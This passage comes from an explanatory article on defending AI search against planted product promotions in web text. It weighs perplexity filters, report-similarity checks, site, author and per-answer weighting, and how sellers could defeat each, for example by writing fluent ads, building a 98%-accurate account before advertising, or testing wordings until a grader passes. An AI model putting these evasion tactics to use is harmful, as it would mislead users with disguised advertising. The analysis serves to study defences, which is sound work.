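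The team tested screening for unusual text, using perplexity and two related measures. Some attacks on AI search use garbled strings of words that are hard for a model to predict, so discarding text with high perplexity can catch them. The planted promotions, however, were ordinary, fluent sentences. The team compared 300 passages containing planted text with 300 that had none, and the planted ones had lower perplexity on average. The filter would therefore have tended to discard honest posts and keep the advertisements.

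Reversing the filter wouldn't help much. In a random pair of passages, one with planted text and one without, the passage with planted text would have the lower perplexity about 67.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A filter against fluent writing would also penalise contributors who write carefully.

The last defence was to check the finished report for signs of manipulation. The team compared each report that named an invented product with a clean report on the same question. On one similarity scale, these pairs averaged between 0.86 and 0.89 in the three systems, higher than the 0.72 to 0.80 for clean reports on different questions about the same topic. A reader or program checking for odd reports would therefore find little unusual in the manipulated ones.

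This comparison may make detection look harder than it is, because reports on the same question should resemble each other more than reports on different ones. Two clean reports on the same question would be a fairer baseline. Even so, a planted recommendation may change only one sentence of a long report. Searching independent websites for the product would probably have exposed the invented names, but it wouldn't stop misleading praise for a real product.

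### One weight for everyone on the page

Changing the weight of a whole site changes the influence of its experts and promoters by the same proportion. Suppose a Reddit thread about a supplement has six honest replies and two from sellers. If Reddit's weight is halved, the thread counts as three honest replies and one from a seller, so sellers still supply a quarter of its advice. The change helps if other sites cover the subject more accurately, but it does little if people discuss the subject only on Reddit.

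Full web addresses don't remove this problem. *Beyond URLs* found that the site's name and the rest of the address each contributed to the benefit. The rest of the address can distinguish a thread about supplements from one about running shoes, but every reply on the page has the same address. Blocking has the same limitation, because it removes honest replies along with the sellers'.

### Weighting by author

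A developer could instead give each contributor a weight, if the training text kept their usernames. Models may even recognise some writers without a name. In the same study, small programs trained on a model's internal numbers identified which of 13 *Guardian* journalists had written an article. The programs were right every time when they used numbers from the model's later layers. But identifying 13 professionals from newspaper articles is much easier than identifying thousands of strangers from short posts, and recognising a writer doesn't show whether that person is right.

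An author's record could provide that information, but most records are too short. Someone who is right 60% of the time has a 22% chance of getting their first three answers right, so a perfect record over three answers is weak evidence of reliability. Over ten answers the chance falls to 0.6%, but few Stack Overflow contributors post even ten times in a year. Somebody would also have to check the answers, because voting rings and popular mistakes would distort a record based on votes.

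An author weight would give contributors something new to game. A seller could post 49 correct answers to easy questions, perhaps with a chatbot's help, and then recommend a product. The account would be 98% accurate, so its one advertisement would get almost as much weight as an expert's answer. The seller could also buy an established account. Separate weights for each subject would make this harder, since correct answers about Python wouldn't add weight to advice on supplements. Checking identities, as Fenda did for its experts, would limit fake accounts but wouldn't stop a real doctor from recommending a product for money.

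### Weighting by answer

Scoring each answer on its own would give a newcomer's correct answer the same chance as an established user's. *TRACE* (2025) does something similar for articles, using a small model that reads each one and scores its reliability from 0.1 to 1. Its training and test articles came from different sources, so the model couldn't do well just by memorising which sources were reliable. Its instructions mention accuracy, verifiability, alternative viewpoints and logical consistency. A seller can imitate most of these by citing a study and discussing a rival product, and the text may not show whether the central claim is true.

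Statistical research suggests that the precision of such scores matters. In *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities*, Jourdan and Flammarion (2026) studied simple probability models in which every example is labeled good or bad. If the labels follow an exact rule, the error in the learned model can shrink roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of examples. If the labels are noisy, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, the same rate as with no labels. With 100 times as many examples, the error would fall to about a hundredth in the first case and a tenth in the second. The result doesn't cover language models or cheating, but it gives developers a reason to try a small set of carefully checked answers alongside millions of votes.

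Contributors could also game answer scores by tailoring their answers to the grader. Suppose a grader passes a misleading advertisement 10% of the time, and a seller can test different wordings before posting. If the results are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 wordings will pass. Keeping the grader secret would slow this down, but sellers could still learn by watching which posts AI search repeats.

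For programming answers, a developer could run the code and lower the weight of those that fail. Good writing is less likely to fool this check, but it catches only the faults that the tests cover. Satisfying both an answer score and an author weight would cost a seller more than satisfying either one alone. However, Dana's flawed answer could do well on both, while the safer answer might come from someone with no record.
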